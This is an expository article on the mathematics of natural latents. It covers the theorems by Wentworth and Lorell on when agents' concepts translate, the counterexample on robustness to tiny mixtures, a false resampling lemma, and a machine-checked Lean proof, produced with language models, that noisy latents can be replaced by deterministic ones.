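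This repair makes the result less general. The main theorem holds for any mediator Bob may use, but the resampling bound applies only if both agents build their latents this way. The bound also doesn't show that either agent's latent determines the other's.

The July bound does not depend on the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which turned out in 2025 to be false. That lemma is about resampling a latent, but the July construction resamples the observables and needs only the chain rule. The other repairs do not use the lemma either.

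### Latents that survive a change of weights

Alice and Bob consider the same two hypotheses and differ only in how they weight them. Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem about this kind of mixture in August 2024, though they were thinking about why the redness of a marker and the redness of a car count as the same thing. The theorem has two versions, which differ in how robust the latent must be.

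In the first version, a latent is natural to within ε whatever the weights. It is therefore natural to within ε under each hypothesis separately, since all the weight could be on that hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell call this version trivial, but here it rules out both X1 and a constant. X1 stops being natural when the weight shifts towards a broken channel, and a constant stops being natural when the weight shifts the other way. The match latent passes, since its errors are at most 1 bit whatever the weights.

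The second version assumes only that a small change in the weights does not change the error to first order. The claimed result is that the error under a hypothesis with weight α is at most ε/α. The proof is sound for redundancy but not for mediation. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip, and X2 always matches it under one hypothesis and never matches it under the other. With equal weights, X1 and X2 are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Its mediation error is zero, the minimum, so a small change in the weights doesn't change it to first order. But under each hypothesis separately, the mediation error is one bit. The mediation proof fails because it treats an average under one hypothesis as an average over all of them.

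The argument therefore depends on the first version, which helps only agents who share a list of hypotheses. A person and an AI system might not share such a list.

### The same environment or the same data

Wentworth and Lorell's third suggestion in the June 2024 post is to assume that the environment has a true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural under it. The main theorem then applies unchanged, but the agents see only samples, so they may not be able to tell which latents are natural. In the channel example they would find out quickly, because seeing two matching million-bit strings once would be overwhelming evidence that the channel works, easily enough to outweigh Bob's 50 bits of initial doubt.

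*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) uses no predictive distributions. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized reasoner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. Two of them, a customer and a bartender, have to agree on what counts as the same kind of drink after seeing the same examples. The data are fixed strings x1, x2 and so on, and program length replaces entropy. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X.

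L mediates if L, together with a separate string of details for each xi, is at most ε bits longer than the shortest description of all the data. L′ is redundant if, for each xi, L′ plus some details is at most ε′ bits longer than the shortest description of that xi. The theorem is that K(L′|L) is at most of order ε + ε′ + log K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for all the data. The proof uses the same diagrams as the probabilistic version, with program lengths in place of entropies.

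In the channel example, the natural latent is the shared string if the two strings match and empty if they are unrelated. Each agent's prior expectations matter much less. If the agents use different programming languages, a footnote says, the errors grow by the length of the program needed to simulate one language in the other. A 50-bit program would hardly matter with a million bits of data.

In this version, the logarithmic term does not vanish when ε and ε′ do, and a commenter asked what the order notation treats as constant. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general. One reviewer liked the mathematics but noted the lack of any rigorous example or proof that such latents exist, and suggested a way to construct one.

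### Whether concepts should be stable here

Some commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the example shows a fault. Suppose a clever experiment decides between two competing theories of the brain. The paper reporting it may contain little information compared with a brain, but it ought to change how neuroscientists divide the brain into parts. The number of bits in the update also depends on how a scientist learns the result. The scientist might be convinced by replicating the experiment from raw data, by reading the paper, or by seeing only the abstract and the authors' names. On this view, there is no reason to expect a small update to cause a proportionally small change in concepts. Another commenter compared the example to a phase change and wanted only some assurance that such points are rare.

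The same discussion included a more basic objection to KL divergence. If people form concepts to predict and control the world, two distributions should count as close when they lead to similar actions. KL divergence between predictions leaves out the effects of an agent's interventions, which a suitable measure would then have to include. One commenter also doubted that a realistic agent would look for a single latent over a mixture of incompatible hypotheses. People usually keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and try to find out which hypothesis is right.

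One commenter in the thread brought up an earlier counterexample about how much optimization a single bit of observation can make possible. Wentworth and Lorell replied briefly that the channel example had grown out of it. Another participant argued that robustness matters for alignment because people need to pin down which concepts they mean, and agents whose models are highly compatible by KL divergence can still have different natural latents.

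The objection about small updates seems right about Alice and Bob's expectations. They should expect very different things from the channel. But Alice may still want to refer to "the message that got through" when talking to someone who doubts that any message did. The match latent lets her do so. It is also a way to keep both hypotheses in view, as the commenter thought realistic agents would. There is no general theorem yet about when such a shared latent exists and how agents with different hypotheses could find it.

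Wentworth acknowledged the gap in September 2025, in the comments on the new version of *Natural Latents*. A reader had pointed out that a theorem for approximate agreement would be powerful. It would mean that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, people's concepts for that part would have to map onto some of its own. Wentworth agreed but said the theorems are not always robust when agreement is only approximate. He offered the Solomonoff version as one way around the problem. The reader was not convinced, because both agents in that version still observe exactly the same data.

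Work from 2026 has clarified the problem without solving it. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, from June, describes how 1% noise destroys an exact shared variable and calls this "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem". The two problems are only partly alike, because allowing a small error is enough to handle the noisy bit but does not fix the channel example, where the latents are already approximate. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out exactly how mediation and redundancy errors trade off for normally distributed variables, but it also gives both observers the same distribution. A footnote places the hardest remaining cases of a different question, whether deterministic latents can replace stochastic ones, in "tiny-mixtures territory", which methods for normal distributions provably cannot handle. A proof settled that question in August 2026, after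 the post appeared.

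## Proving that a noisy latent can be replaced by a deterministic one

The main theorem is simplest for deterministic latents, but until August 2026 Wentworth and Lorell did not know how much they lost by leaving out the noisy ones. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and a person gets goose pimples below about the same temperature. The temperature explains why the fog and goose pimples occur together, and anyone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. The temperature is therefore a good stochastic natural latent, but it is a bad deterministic one because a foggy mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature. A good deterministic replacement is whether the room is cold enough for fog. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a replacement nearly as good as the original always exists.

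In the March 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, written for the proceedings of the ILIAD conference on the mathematics of alignment, Wentworth and Lorell chose the generality of stochastic latents over a cleaner theorem. A proof of the conjecture would give them both the generality and the cleaner theorem.

Stochastic latents are also easier to look for in data. If each of three variables mediates between the other two, then any one of them is a stochastic natural latent for the other two. The conjecture then implies that each of the three nearly determines the same fact.

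### Why the exact case is easy

With zero error, we can replace a noisy latent L with the beliefs that an observer forms about it.

1. Exact redundancy means that X1 and X2 always lead to the same beliefs about L. Call these beliefs B. B is a function of X1 and also a function of X2.
2. For someone who knows B, the observables provide no further information about L. Learning L therefore doesn't change the probabilities of X1 and X2 either.
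3. X1 and X2 are independent given L. They remain independent given L and B, because learning B only rules out some values of X1 and, separately, some values of X2.
4. By step 2 we can now drop L, so X1 and X2 are independent given B alone.

B is the block label from the exact case. If L consists of the temperature and the roll of an unrelated die, every observation leads to the same beliefs about the roll, so B does not depend on it.

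This argument fails when there are even small errors. Two batches of 500 coin flips lead to almost the same beliefs about the coin's bias, but rarely to exactly the same ones. The beliefs from the first batch reveal its exact number of heads, but the second batch does not. Rounding the proportion of heads to one of ten bands works much better here, with a total deterministic error only about 30% larger than the total stochastic error of the bias. But a proof has to cover every distribution, including those where rounding can't help because the latent has only two values.

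### The bounty and the first proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, then a deterministic one exists with errors of about 2ε or 3ε. They would use their judgement on whether to pay for a much larger bound. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

In August they announced their own two-step proof, with a bound of 9ε, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

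1. *Resample.* Replace L with a fresh draw from its distribution given X2. The new latent is related to X1 only through X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. A lemma they had already published limits the other redundancy error and the mediation error to 9ε.
2. *Merge.* Keeping that zero, improve the latent until no error can fall without another rising. If two values of this optimal latent can occur with the same value of X2, they make identical predictions about X1, so merging them does no harm. After all the merging, each value of X2 goes with only one value of the latent, which is therefore a function of X2.

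Wentworth noted at the time that optimal latents don't generally have the property used in the second step. The property depends on the exact zero from the first step.

### The lemma that failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When the proof appeared, they decided to work through it and improve the bound instead. After about 20 hours they found that the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was false.

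The lemma assumes a latent L whose redundancy errors, I(L;X1|X2) and I(L;X2|X1), are at most ε. If L′ is a fresh draw of L given X2, then I(L′;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε. The factor of 9 arises because the KL divergence between two close enough distributions is roughly proportional to the square of an ordinary distance. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which squares to 9ε.

To extend this to large errors, Wentworth and Lorell diluted the latent L, making a new latent that equals L with some small probability and is otherwise blank. Dilution shrinks every error in the same proportion, so a counterexample with large errors would imply one with tiny errors. But dilution leaves the ratios between probabilities unchanged, and the geometric approximation is accurate only when those ratios are close to 1. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability p and another gives it a millionth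 of p. The outcome's true contribution to the KL divergence is then more than six times the approximate one, however small p is.

A simple example shows how resampling can go wrong. X1 is a fair coin flip, and X2 copies it, except that when X1 is 0, X2 has a one-in-a-million chance of being 1. L is an alarm that goes off 1% of the time when both are 1 and never otherwise.

- L has one nonzero redundancy error, because X2 = 1 very slightly overstates the chance of an alarm. The error is about 7 billionths of a bit.
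- The resampled alarm L′ goes off 1% of the time whenever X2 = 1, even if X1 = 0. Someone who knows that X1 = 0 is almost certain that X2 = 0 too, and an alarm proves them wrong. The error is now about 100 billionths of a bit, nearly 14 times as large.

Making the copying mistake ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to this multiple, so no fixed multiple is large enough. The lemma excludes zero probabilities, but replacing the zeros here with tiny positive numbers hardly changes the errors.

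Gillen and Harwood's own counterexamples were more extreme. One that Lorell and Wentworth helped to strengthen has parameters of 10^-90 and 10^-91, where ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before taking the result seriously. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and attributed them to numerical error. Their searches had suggested a true multiple of about 8, just under the bound of 9 they thought they had proved.

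Wentworth and Lorell were at first more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory", which turned out to be too pessimistic. The theorems in the September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* assume deterministic latents, and their proofs don't use resampling. But Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason for thinking that they could make this assumption without loss of generality.

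### Attempts at repair

Their first idea was to measure only errors in predictions about the observables, after averaging over the latent. But a commenter noticed that every latent would then satisfy the redundancy conditions. With help from a language model, they then proved that imposing both redundancy conditions in turn moves a distribution no further from the original than the sum of the distances it moves when each is imposed separately. This didn't repair the proof, which needs a limit on the errors of the resampled latent itself.

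Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture another way. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood points out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), and a copy of one observable has a total error equal to the uncertainty about that observable given the other. The conjecture would follow if the smallest of these errors were always at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic latent.

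A commenter showed that this can't work in general. In the counterexample, two strings share k random bits, and each has k more random bits of its own. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and the two copies each have an error of k bits.

The approach does better when each observable has only two values. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood studied a fair coin flip and a noisy copy of it. The gap between the best stochastic and deterministic latents is largest when the copy is wrong about 11% of the time. At that error rate, the best stochastic latent matches the two flips about 95% of the time if they agree, and is a coin flip if they don't. The table gives its errors in bits.

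| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The best noisy latent | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.275 |

The noisy latent is better by a factor of 1.82 because it is a compromise between the other two. If the copy is wrong more than a quarter of the time, a constant does as well as any latent they found. They call this "almost" a proof for fair flips, since they did not rule out a better stochastic latent elsewhere. Searches over observables with three values gave ratios of up to about 1.79. They had no good leads on a general proof, but thought an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

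### A machine-checked proof

Lorell published a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, there is a function F of the observables such that, for every latent L,

I(X1;X2|F) + H(F|X1) + H(F|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|L) + I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1)],

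where C = 1771. The left-hand side is the total deterministic error of F, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of L. The constant is the same for every distribution, however many values the observables have. The result is stronger than the conjecture in one respect, because a single F works for every L.

Other people soon lowered the constant, again with AI models. One contributor used Anthropic's Fable to reduce it to 698, and a later proof reached 96, which appears to be the lowest value published. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true value was about 1.84, but a contributor has since shown that it is at least 1.948.

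Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. One researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell's post appeared. With a little extra code, Lorell's files proved that version too. The researcher also ran the result through a stricter checker designed to catch attempts to cheat.

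The need for this kind of check became clear when another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables. The contributor meant to cover latents that any single observable determines, but the first version covered only a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent is determined by all the observables but one. The proof now covers both forms and the cases in between, with a bound that depends on the number of observables.

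### What the constant means

If a latent has a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits, C = 1771 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.771 bits. With C = 96 the bound is 0.096 bits, and with C = 2 it would be 0.002. By the main theorem, any exact mediator that Bob uses then determines the new latent to within the same number of bits, so Alice can start with a noisy latent and still get a translation guarantee.

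These bounds are useful only if they are smaller than the errors of a constant latent and of a copy of either observable. With two-valued observables, at least one of these latents always has an error of at most half a bit. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's error is below about 0.0003 bits for C = 1771, or 0.005 bits for C = 96.

For the two batches of 500 coin flips, C = 96 gives a bound of about 96 bits, while a constant latent has an error of 3.4 bits. Closing the gap by collecting more flips would take around 10^58 per batch, because the shared information grows so slowly. With C near 2, 500 flips per batch would already give a useful bound.

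The theorem also concerns total error, and a natural way to strengthen it fails. One contributor wanted to bound F's redundancy errors while keeping its mediation error no larger than L's. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. In it, X1 is a fair bit, X2 is a copy of X1 that is wrong 1% of the time, and L equals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. L has a mediation error of 0.910 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0008 bits. A constant F has a mediation error of 0.919 bits, slightly more than L's. Any other function of X1 and X2 has a redundancy error of at least 0.081 bits, a hundred times L's. This ratio grows without bound as the probability that L is blank approaches 1.

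This example is far from contradicting the theorem itself, because the constant's total error is only about 1% higher than L's. A version that lets the mediation error grow by a fixed factor might still be true.

### Was it worth sixteen months?

The exact result has a proof of four short steps, but a proof of the approximate one came only about sixteen months after the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the first four months on the approximate result and said that it was holding up their other work. Lorell described the finished proof as unfit "for even impolite human company" and had not studied its internals closely. Lorell thinks a proof with a nearly optimal constant would probably be more informative, since a loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. One person who worked on the improvements doubted that the result was especially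 important to the wider research programme.

The exact theorem applies to almost nothing that people would want to model, and it leaves open whether small errors could keep growing as the observables become more complicated. The new theorem rules this out for two observables, although the constant in its error bound is still too large for most practical purposes.

The failed lemma is the best argument for the extra work. With zero error it is true and nearly trivial, because X1 and X2 give the same distribution for L, and a fresh draw from that distribution is related to the observables exactly as L was. One couldn't tell from the exact case that, with error ε, the lemma fails for every fixed multiple of ε. Wentworth and Lorell built a proof on it and closed their bounty, and the mistake was found only because two other people tried to improve the constant 9.
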